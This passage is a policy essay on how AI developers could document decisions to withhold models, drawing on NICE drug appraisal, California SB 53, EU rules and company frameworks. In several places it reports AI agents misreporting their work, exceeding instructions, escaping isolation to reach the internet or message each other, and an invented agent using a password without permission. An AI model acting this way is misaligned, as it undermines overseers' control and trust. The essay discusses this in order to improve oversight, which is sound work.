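| What is uncertain? | The doubts that the committee identified | Whether safeguards can block the most dangerous outputs | Unclear | Unclear |
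| What data will be collected? | Those listed in the data collection agreement | Flaws found and fixed, and lessons for the industry | Unclear | Unclear |
| When does it end? | On an agreed date, within five years | No date; Anthropic expected "many months" | Within days | No known date |
| Are there published results? | Yes, in the updated guidance | Yes, in an update and on a public dashboard | No known results | No known results |

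Project Glasswing comes closest to managed access. However, Anthropic's main uncertainty was whether its safeguards would stop attackers, and its partners were collecting data about software flaws. The evidence that supported the release of Fable 5 came from people who tried to break the safeguards, and Anthropic could have commissioned those tests without a partner programme. Trustworthy partners are also the wrong people to study if the worry is misuse, whereas patients in managed access usually resemble those who will get the drug if NICE approves it.

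The project makes more sense as a head start for defenders, in which case the most important result is how many flaws people repaired before attackers had similar tools. The Cloud Security Alliance calculated that by 22 May, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 6%. By 2 November they had fixed 629 of 5,087, or about 12%, according to Anthropic's public dashboard. These figures leave out what the partners fixed in their own products, and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. Still, the head start looks too short for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. If Anthropic had promised to wait until maintainers had repaired half the reported flaws, it would probably still have been waiting in November.

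Anthropic has good reason to keep the details of unrepaired flaws secret, so for each flaw its dashboard shows a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the company has not altered the text. Other developers could do the same with confidential test results for models they withhold.

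After the general release, Anthropic began to collect data more relevant to misuse. It keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find harmless requests that the classifiers block by mistake. This resembles approving a drug while a study continues. For the two to be equivalent, the company would have to say in advance which findings would lead it to tighten or relax the restrictions, and publish the results.

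### Is a dangerous model good publicity?

When a company announces that its product is too powerful to sell freely, it also advertises the product. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". Schneier, who has written about computer security for decades, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and accused the press of repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. He also found it odd that the data showed so many reported flaws and so few repairs, and objected that the company was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. A reader commented that the publicity came conveniently close to Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

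Anthropic explained that it had left out details because security researchers normally keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a repair becomes available, so that users have time to update their software. Many of the details have since appeared on the dashboard, and outsiders have found fault with them. The security company VulnCheck, for instance, noticed that some flaws appeared to have been repaired before Anthropic reported them, so not every repair on the list can be credited to the model.

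Most of the evidence on the model's ability goes against Schneier. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose which of these results to quote, but it did not produce them. The software developer Simon Willison thought from the start that the restriction was justified (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

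Anthropic may still have had a commercial motive. The restriction presumably reduced its sales, but the company planned to charge partners $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they put into the model and $125 per million that it produced, two and a half times what it later charged for Fable 5. A decision can be good for both safety and publicity, and outsiders are unlikely to discover which mattered more to the people who made it. They can more usefully check whether the company published evidence that could have embarrassed it, as Anthropic did when it reported how few flaws anyone had repaired.

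### Who gets the head start

The partners gained an advantage whatever Anthropic's motives were. They included companies that compete with Anthropic in AI, such as Google, and companies that sell security products, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Smaller security firms without access had to compete with rivals that could use a better model to improve their products. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June but declined to name them. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid drawing attackers' attention to them, but secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect.

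Anthropic chose large organisations because a flaw in their software affects everyone who uses it. It estimated that a major attack on most of the June entrants could affect more than 100 million people. On that reasoning, a fair draw among all applicants would have protected fewer people. Anthropic also expected many rivals to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, so it wanted the most important software repaired first. Three months after that forecast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which met the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

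These are good reasons to start with a small group, but they become weaker the longer the group stays small. Anthropic has since widened access in a way that limits the danger. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can instruct a model directly. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested repairs cannot ask the model for an attack. A hospital or small firm can therefore benefit from the model through a security product without the vetting that direct access requires.

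Anthropic still decides who gets direct access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest model as available to vetted organisations through the company's verification programmes. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects like it. Such a body could also decide who qualifies for access, as NICE and NHS England do for medicines, without competing with applicants or selling them the model.

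## What laws and company policies require to be written down

California law probably helps explain why Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI published none for GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic gave its model to outside partners, which counts as deployment in California, while OpenAI apparently gave its model to no customers. The two companies may also have different attitudes to openness.

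### California: reports at release, summaries of internal use

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. Some of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

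The main public document is the transparency report. A developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that this duty applies to smaller frontier developers too. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses, and large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

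*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so the law almost certainly required Anthropic to write a report, although a much shorter one would have been enough. A developer doesn't have to write a report if it shows a model only to outside testers or keeps it for its own staff.

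A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public does not see these summaries, because the law exempts them from the state's public records rules.

They also cover only extreme dangers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work might never come close to that threshold. OpenAI could therefore have let its staff use GPT-6.1 Astra every day without telling the state about the faults that led to its cancellation.

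A developer must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, whether or not the model is on sale. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The state could therefore receive a confidential report about a model unknown to the public.

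### Europe: reasons for going ahead

The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply. The code is voluntary, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

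The chapter comes closer than SB 53 to imposing a duty not to deploy. In its fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to define how much systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm) is acceptable, and to decide on that basis whether to keep developing a model, put it on the market or use it. If the risk is unacceptable, they must do whatever it takes to reduce it before proceeding. That can mean keeping the model off the market, restricting it, or withdrawing or recalling it.

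The code requires the fullest explanation when a developer decides to deploy. A developer that puts a model on the market must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report (Covington, *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, and how the company decided to proceed. A developer that keeps its model off the market does not have to submit a model report, although the same contents would make a good record of that decision if "acceptable" were changed to "unacceptable".

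A developer that withholds a model may still have to keep some records. Signatories to the code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and give this information to the AI Office on request. A decision to withhold a model because of systemic risk seems to qualify, but officials are unlikely to ask about a model they don't know exists. The code's separate transparency chapter requires developers to keep a model's documentation for ten years after putting it on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields. That period doesn't begin if the model is never put on the market.

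A developer that cancels a model before launch could also argue that the Act did not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluation as integral to a model's entire life, including development. The Act's preamble suggests that purely internal use is exempt only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for its maker's commercial products might not qualify.

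### New York and the White House accord

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53, although developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The prohibition would have given developers a good reason to keep records of the models they held back, in case they had to defend their releases in court, although it would not have required them to put a decision not to deploy in writing.

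The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could require companies to document decisions not to release a product, since internal controls operate whether or not a product is launched.

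### Who decides at the three companies

A company that cancels a model usually already has evidence about it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that company policies typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The policies differ more in who sees the results than in when the evaluations take place.

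| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which policy? | Preparedness Framework (2025) and Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3, 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, 2025) |
| Who decides? | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The Responsible Scaling Officer has the final say on how a new model affects the risk assessment | An internal governance body |
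| What does the company document? | Capabilities, safeguards and the reasons for accepting a risk | The overall risk from its models, and how new models change it | A safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability level |
| What does the board do? | A board committee oversees safety decisions | The board approves changes to the policy | The framework gives it no specific role |
| What does the company publish? | A system card at launch | A system card at launch, and a risk report every three to six months | A model card and safety results at launch |

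OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules. The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, according to OpenAI. If the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI documents why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The framework does not require the company to document why a risk is unacceptable.

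This makes sense, because a company that takes a risk should have to justify it. The AI rules concentrate on the people a release might harm. NICE, however, explains more when it refuses a medicine, because it has to consider the patients who would go without it.

Every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update the model reports for its most capable models. It can skip an update if, for example, a model's capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month. A cancelled model probably has no such report, so nothing in this process would prompt OpenAI to reconsider it.

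The framework also has a category, "loss of control", that covers faults similar to those of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI ranks models in three tiers by their autonomy, their ability to deceive and their potential for unauthorised action. A model in the second tier, for example, can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluations. But OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory, and the framework covers only severe harms, such as those involving more than 50 deaths. Jain's "bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra was probably stricter, since a company would not normally sell an agent that misreports its work, even if the agent was unlikely to cause harm that severe.

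eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI considered its original Preparedness Framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The 2025 version that replaced it still tied publication to release. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model launch.

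Outsiders also disagree with OpenAI about how well its board oversees safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, argues that the nonprofit foundation in charge of the company shows early signs of exercising too little oversight, and suspects that it lacks the necessary staff and access. The campaign acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public, which makes its claim hard to confirm. Publishing even redacted minutes of a board discussion about GPT-6.1 Astra would help settle the question.

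Anthropic's policy depends less on launches. Since version 3 took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks. An unreleased model can therefore appear in a public document just because the next report is due. But Anthropic decides whether an internal model is risky enough to include, and a model shelved before staff began to use it would probably not qualify.

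Google DeepMind's framework relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. When a model reaches a critical capability level, at which it could cause severe harm without safeguards, a governance body must approve the safety case before general release. Version 3 extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that can speed up AI research. If a model poses a serious risk to public safety that Google has not reduced, the company aims to tell the appropriate government authorities. That could apply to a withheld model, but the public would not necessarily be told.

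### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI has begun to do some of its paperwork earlier. On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines propose requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and feedback. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called that an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

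In November, OpenAI described reviews for the remaining stages of a model's life cycle, in a document summarised by a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. Each review assesses the safeguards as well as the model. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide against release.

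OpenAI calls the move from research to internal deployment a major change in risk. In the research environment, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once staff begin to use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model would behave.

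Under these rules, a model that OpenAI withholds from customers should have gone through at least one review, and two if the company rejected it at the final stage. The advisory group may examine each decision, and the board committee oversees the process. OpenAI should therefore have much of the material it would need to record a decision not to deploy. But it issues a system card only when it releases a model externally, and it has not promised to publish the result of a review that a model fails.

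### What happens to the record of a withheld model

The table brings together the main documents and applies them to a model that the developer never gives to outsiders.

| Document | Who receives it? | What triggers it? | Does a fully withheld model need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | Deployment to a third party | No |
| SB 53 summary of internal risk | California's emergency office | A regular schedule | Only if the developer has assessed catastrophic risk from its internal use |
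| SB 53 incident report | California's emergency office | A critical safety incident | Only after such an incident |
| EU model report | The AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | Release on the EU market | No |
| EU information on key decisions | The AI Office | A request | Possibly |
| OpenAI system card | The public | External release | No |
| OpenAI stage review | OpenAI's decision-makers | A proposed move to the next stage | Yes, if OpenAI proposes such a move |
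| Anthropic risk report | The public | A regular schedule | Only if internal use poses significantly greater risks |

Three of the four documents that the public may see depend on a model's release. A developer can therefore train a model, find a serious fault and shelve the model without having to explain the decision to the public.

Restricted release is the clearest exception. Because Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with partners, California law required it to publish a report on a model that most Californians could not use. This creates an odd incentive, since a company must publish a report if it lets a few trusted customers try a risky model, but not if it keeps the model to itself.

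An incident can also lead a company to disclose information about a model it has withheld. The unnamed model that helped to break into Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, yet OpenAI published a report on the break-in on 26 August. According to 日本時事新聞, the report described how supposedly isolated agents used an internal software service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also published their own investigations. The public has no similarly detailed account of how GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved.

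OpenAI now has a procedure for publishing such accounts. It investigates when a safeguard fails, even if no harm results, and discloses the incident where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if colleagues disagree. 日本時事新聞 reports one case from September in which an agent in training used a flaw in a network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI disclosed this unflattering delay while the model was still in training, so it can evidently publish candid accounts of unreleased systems. It could let employees propose accounts of cancelled models for publication in the same way.

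SB 53 offers two weaker protections, neither of which requires a company to explain a refusal. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, so a company that cites those risks to explain a refusal must do so honestly. It also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

Lawmakers had reasons besides customers' needs to require reports only when a model is released. Developers discard many experimental versions that would not interest outsiders, and a detailed report on a dangerous model could help attackers or competitors. These are good arguments against requiring a report on every abandoned experiment, but weaker ones against requiring a report on a model that a company has tested, proposed for release and then rejected.

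The European Medicines Agency can publish why a company withdrew a drug application because the company had already applied for approval. AI developers don't apply to anyone before a launch, but OpenAI's review before external deployment comes at much the same point in development. If a failed review triggered publication, the company would already have the evidence and a decision to explain, and it would not have to report every experiment it dropped earlier.

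## Writing the record

A non-deployment record summarises, in a page or two, the test results, meeting notes and memories behind a decision. It includes what the organisation decided, who made the decision, the evidence they used, and what would reopen it.

Developers already write other documents about their models, but these have a different purpose. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that an assurance case (the wider category that includes safety cases) is about a system, whereas a decision record is about one decision. Software teams' "architecture decision records" are more similar to decision records. They give a decision's context and consequences, and teams keep them on file even after changing the decision. But they have no place for the authority or rule behind the decision, or for a way to challenge it.

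Brandes proposes testing a decision record by whether a reader who has only the record and the documents it cites can explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions for a record to answer by leaving out each answer in turn and asking which of these things the reader could no longer do. The form below covers most of these questions. It also has fields for the options compared and what is lost by refusing, which matter in health appraisal, and for internal use, which matters for AI.

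### The form and its twelve fields

The entries in the table come from an invented hospital that has turned down one function of an AI tool for reading chest X-rays.

| Field | Poor entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| System and capability | "The AI imaging tool" | Version 4.2; only the function that clears normal X-rays without a radiologist |
| Use and users | "Radiology" | Adult outpatients at two sites; the hospital did not consider emergency patients |
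| Options compared | "We looked at alternatives" | Present practice; the tool alone; the tool with a radiologist checking one X-ray in ten |
| Decision and category | "Not proceeding at this time" | Refusal, because the evidence is weak; not a finding that the tool is unsafe |
| Rule applied | "Did not meet our bar" | Imaging policy, section 3: a new tool must not miss more cancers than present practice |
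| Evidence and its quality | "Extensive testing" | The maker's study of 9,000 X-rays from another country; no local data |
| Main uncertainties, ranked | "Further work is needed" | 1. Missed cancers among local patients, which could reverse the decision. 2. Staff time saved, which could not |
| Cost of refusal | "No impact on patients" | About 400 patients a month wait two days longer for a normal result |
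| Dissent | "The group reached a consensus" | One radiologist wanted a trial at one site; the committee replied that it had nobody to supervise it |
| Continuing internal use | (blank) | Researchers run the tool on stored X-rays; no result reaches a patient |
| Review triggers | "We will keep this under review" | Publication of the maker's UK study, or 1 June 2027, whichever comes first |
| Who decided | "The hospital" | The medical director, on the imaging committee's advice; objections go to the committee's secretary |

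A developer needs to give the exact model version because it may train many models from the same base. It also needs to specify the capability just as precisely, since the hospital may be happy to keep the rest of the tool.

Brandes warns that people read short labels too broadly. They may take "released" to mean that anyone can use an item for any purpose, and they can misread "withheld" in a similar way. The category should therefore include the type of reason, such as danger, weak evidence, cost or a change of commercial plans, and a few words on what the decision does not establish.

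The options should include carrying on as before and at least one step between full release and none. The organisation should list them before the results arrive, as NICE does in its scope. Otherwise it can easily leave out an option that would have looked better than the one it chose.

A record that says only "did not meet our bar" leaves out what the bar is and how far the system fell short. The organisation should quote its rule and then apply it to the evidence. Many organisations omit the second step even when they have to fill in a form. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account. Brandes examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, and in 18 of them no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked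 the results.

Software cannot fully solve this problem. The basic check for Brandes's record format accepted a record in which the claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. Stricter checks catch blank fields but not meaningless phrases. Before finalising a record, the organisation should therefore ask a colleague who was not involved to explain the decision from the record alone.

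For each test, the organisation should record the name, date, size and result, who ran it, and how far to trust it, including whether the AI model seemed to recognise the test. It should then list the uncertainties, starting with the one most likely to reverse the decision, even if another is larger. Questions whose answers would not change the decision should come last.

The entry on dissent is useful only if the objection came early enough to affect the decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that somebody whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision should challenge it beforehand. The record should then show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. The paper is mainly about decisions to go ahead. When a developer is about to withhold a model, the challenger should make the case for releasing it, because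 no outside company will appeal against the decision.

Companies can easily appear to answer the question about internal use without doing so. According to Ray, Saachi Jain said of GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". This is a sensible aim, but it leaves open whether OpenAI's staff were using the model.

The organisation should complete the form before it acts on the decision. If it waits, readers cannot tell the real reasons from ones somebody thought of later. Brandes's software flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision. US courts apply a related rule to government agencies, which may later elaborate on their original reasons but may not add new ones. A developer could follow the same rule by adding dated notes to a record and never rewriting it.

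### A completed record

The worked example earlier concerned an invented model with a 10% chance of being harmful. A safe model was worth +100 to society. A harmful one was worth −600 if the developer published the weights, or −150 if it offered hosted access and could withdraw the model in time. Now suppose that the test, which is right 90% of the time for both safe and harmful models, flags this one. The chance of harm rises to 50%, and hosted access is worth:

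0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25

The developer of this model, an agent called Harrow 3.1, might fill in the form as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and capability | Harrow 3.1, build 7, an agent that repairs software. The decision concerns its ability to act without asking. |
| Use and users | Paying customers, who would connect it to their own code and files. |
| Options compared | Publish the weights: −250. Hosted access for all customers: −25. Hosted access for a tenth of them: −2.5. Withhold: 0. Permission before every action: rejected, because testers soon approved requests unread. |
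| Decision and category | Delay, for safety reasons. The company has not concluded that the model is harmful. |
| Rule applied | Release policy, section 4: the expected value to society must be above zero. For hosted access, the chance of harm must be below 40%. |
| Evidence and its quality | Scope Test 5, 2 December 2026: the model used a password without permission in 31 of 500 simulated tasks. The limit is 10. The test's 90% accuracy is an estimate from only 40 earlier models. No outsider has repeated the test. |
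| Main uncertainties, ranked | 1. Whether this is a false alarm. A pass on an independent test of equal accuracy would cut the chance of harm to 10% and reverse the decision. 2. The starting estimate of 10%, which is a judgement. If it were below about 7%, hosted access would be worthwhile. 3. Whether the company could withdraw the model in time. If not, release would be worse still, so the decision would stand. |
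| Cost of refusal | Customers lose a benefit of 100 if the model is safe. Small firms without programmers lose most. |
| Dissent | One member of the safety board wanted to give the model to a tenth of customers and learn from real use. Overruled, because simulated tasks can answer the main question without exposing customers. |
| Continuing internal use | Twelve researchers study the fault on a sealed network. No other staff or automated process may use the model. |
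| Review triggers | The result of the independent test, or 1 March 2027, whichever comes first. |
| Who decided | Dana Reyes, head of release, on the safety board's advice (four votes to one), 4 December 2026. Objections go to the board's secretary. |

At the 40% limit, the expected benefit of hosted access equals the expected harm (0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150). The 10% figure after a pass assumes that the new test makes different mistakes from Scope Test 5. If both tests miss the same behaviour, or the developer has trained the model to pass them, a pass is much weaker evidence.

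A critic could accept every test result in this record and still object that −150 understates the harm to outsiders, or that the dissenting board member was right. Brandes separates these objections to a decision from the question of whether its record is adequate, because a good record of a wrong decision lets a reviewer find the mistake. However, the critic cannot tell from the record whether the model really used a password in 31 tasks, so somebody from outside the company needs to see the test logs.

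### How NICE limits redaction

NICE has had to balance openness and secrecy for decades, and secrecy grew for much of that time. *Audit of data redaction practices in NICE technology appraisals* (Osipenko, 2021) covers 408 appraisals published up to September 2019. NICE had redacted documents for 333 of them (82%), removing clinical results in 66% of appraisals and data on side effects in 31%. By 2019/20, every appraisal had some redaction, and passages often stayed hidden for years.

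In 2023, NICE, Canada's drug agency (then called CADTH) and the American non-profit Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER) agreed to redact less from their appraisal reports. Their *Position statement* explains that the public expected more openness and that medical journals no longer treated data in an appraisal report as already published. For evaluations starting after April 2023, NICE and CADTH stopped routinely removing clinical data that was awaiting publication. ICER still allows companies to withhold such data, but only for 12 months, while NICE's remaining redactions have no expiry date.

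NICE's *Principles for marking and redacting confidential information in technology appraisals* (2023) sets out the minimum a company must disclose when it keeps a number secret. If it withholds the results of an indirect comparison between two treatments, it must still say which treatment did better and how uncertain the comparison is. If it withholds the net health benefit, it must say whether the figure is positive or negative. The committee and the external assessment group see the full documents, while companies and the public see only the redacted version.

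Under its manual, NICE can also make a company justify keeping information confidential. If somebody argues, for instance at an appeal, that fairness requires disclosure, the owner of the information must promptly reconsider. An owner that still refuses must be ready to assert publicly that the material is confidential and provide evidence for keeping it so. Otherwise, NICE may stop treating it as confidential.

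These reforms have not made prices public. Wilkes, Mohammad and colleagues found in *Confidential Prices in NICE Health Technology Assessment* that 67 of the 69 appraisals published between April 2024 and March 2025 involved at least one secret price. In 55 of them, a treatment other than the one under appraisal had a secret price, so even the company applying may not know its own treatment's true cost per QALY. NICE now tells companies which £10,000 range the figure falls in. An AI developer that considers an exact test score too sensitive to publish could likewise publish a range and state which side of its limit the score fell on.

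### Three versions of the record

A developer could write one full record and prepare three versions of it. The public version would go online. A regulator or independent assessor would get a fuller version under a confidentiality agreement, much as NICE's assessment group does. The internal version would contain the technical material that staff need to repeat the tests. The table shows what each version of the Harrow record should contain.

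| Field | Public version | Assessor's version | Internal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and capability | Permanent name and general description | Exact build and detailed capability results | Also the location of the files |
| Use and users | In full | In full | In full |
| Options compared | Each option and why the company rejected it | Also all estimates and sales forecasts | Same as the assessor's |
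| Decision and category | In full | In full | In full |
| Rule applied | In full | In full | In full |
| Evidence and its quality | Test names, results or ranges, and known weaknesses | Also methods, full results and access to logs | Also test tasks, code and all logs |
| Main uncertainties | Ranked list, without technical details of attacks | In full | In full |
| Cost of refusal | In full | In full | Also the names of affected customers |
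| Dissent | The argument and the reply | Also the objector's name | The argument and the reply |
| Continuing internal use | Number of users and their purpose | Also access controls and monitoring results | Same as the assessor's |
| Review triggers | In full | In full | In full |
| Who decided | Name of the person responsible | All names | All names |

The company gives the objector's name to the assessor but leaves it out of the internal version. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend leaving such names with an outside supervisor, so that junior staff can object without damaging their careers. People at the meeting will know who objected, but an internal document may circulate for years among managers who decide on promotions. The assessor also needs the sales forecasts to judge whether commercial reasons influenced a decision that the company attributes to safety.

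The public version should leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the prompts that bring out a dangerous ability, the flaws a model found in other companies' software, and the kinds of misuse that the developer's monitoring misses. The assessor should read the most dangerous material on the developer's premises, since every extra copy could be stolen. A general description is usually much safer. When OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, attackers learned nothing about how to use them.

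Secrecy can also put people at risk. A company whose software contains a flaw needs to know about it before attackers do, so the AI developer should tell that company privately, as Anthropic did with the flaws found by Mythos Preview. The full set of test tasks should still remain secret, because later models might learn the tasks from published copies and pass without being any safer.

A developer that chooses its own redactions may hide whatever embarrasses it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a stated reason and a time limit for anything withheld, and would never allow a company to conceal that a record exists. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, describes similar proposals by Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues. A drug company would give the page and line of each passage it wanted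 to hide and explain why the passage was confidential, but the FDA would make the final decision. If the redactions made a letter unreadable, the agency would publish a neutral summary. For an AI record, the assessor could make the final decision on redactions.

### Objections to publishing a refusal

Publishing the record may show rivals what a developer's best model can do. Even a general description reveals that a capability is achievable, which could persuade a competitor to spend more on pursuing it. This objection is serious when a company withholds a model because it is too capable. It is weaker when the reason is a fault, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, because learning that a model misreports its work does not help a competitor build a better one.

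Delaying publication of the sensitive parts would reduce the problem, but ICER's 12 months would be too long. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so with that delay outsiders would have had to judge the new model without the cancelled model's results. A developer could publish the basic record at once and the sensitive parts when it releases a successor or after six months, whichever comes first. Material that would still help attackers should stay secret for longer.

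Lawyers may object that if a later model with the same fault harms someone, the victim can use the record to show that the company knew about the fault. But even without a record, a court may order the company to hand over emails and test results that show the same thing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a record protects people who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, because it shows what they knew and how they answered any warnings. It offers little protection to a company that ignored its own findings, but that is not a good reason to let companies avoid writing one.

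Fear of lawsuits could still make records less honest. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who altered the timing or content of records, classified events favourably or falsified records. The temptation to do this grows with the damage a public record could cause, which is another reason to give an assessor access to the original logs.

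The objection about fairness is harder to answer while publication is voluntary. A company that explains why it withheld a model invites bad headlines that a competitor avoids by quietly dropping a similar one. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the first AI company to publish its decisions may harm its reputation. Drug companies have the same worry. In BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures*, a source says that smaller companies want to control what investors hear, which becomes difficult when the FDA publishes its refusal letters immediately.

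A duty on every developer would remove most of this disadvantage. Investors and journalists would see refusals from all the large companies and could learn to treat them as a normal part of development. The duty would also have to cover models that companies withdraw just before a review they expect to fail, as European rules do for medicines.

The FDA's experience suggests that such a duty needs a firm legal basis. In September 2025, the FDA promised to publish new refusal letters promptly and to include the companies' names. An expert quoted by Regulatory Focus argued that the agency's own regulations forbid it to reveal that an unapproved application exists. In April 2026, the FDA suspended the policy after an unnamed company filed a petition. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026), the company complained that the agency had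 failed to remove some confidential information and had given companies too little say.

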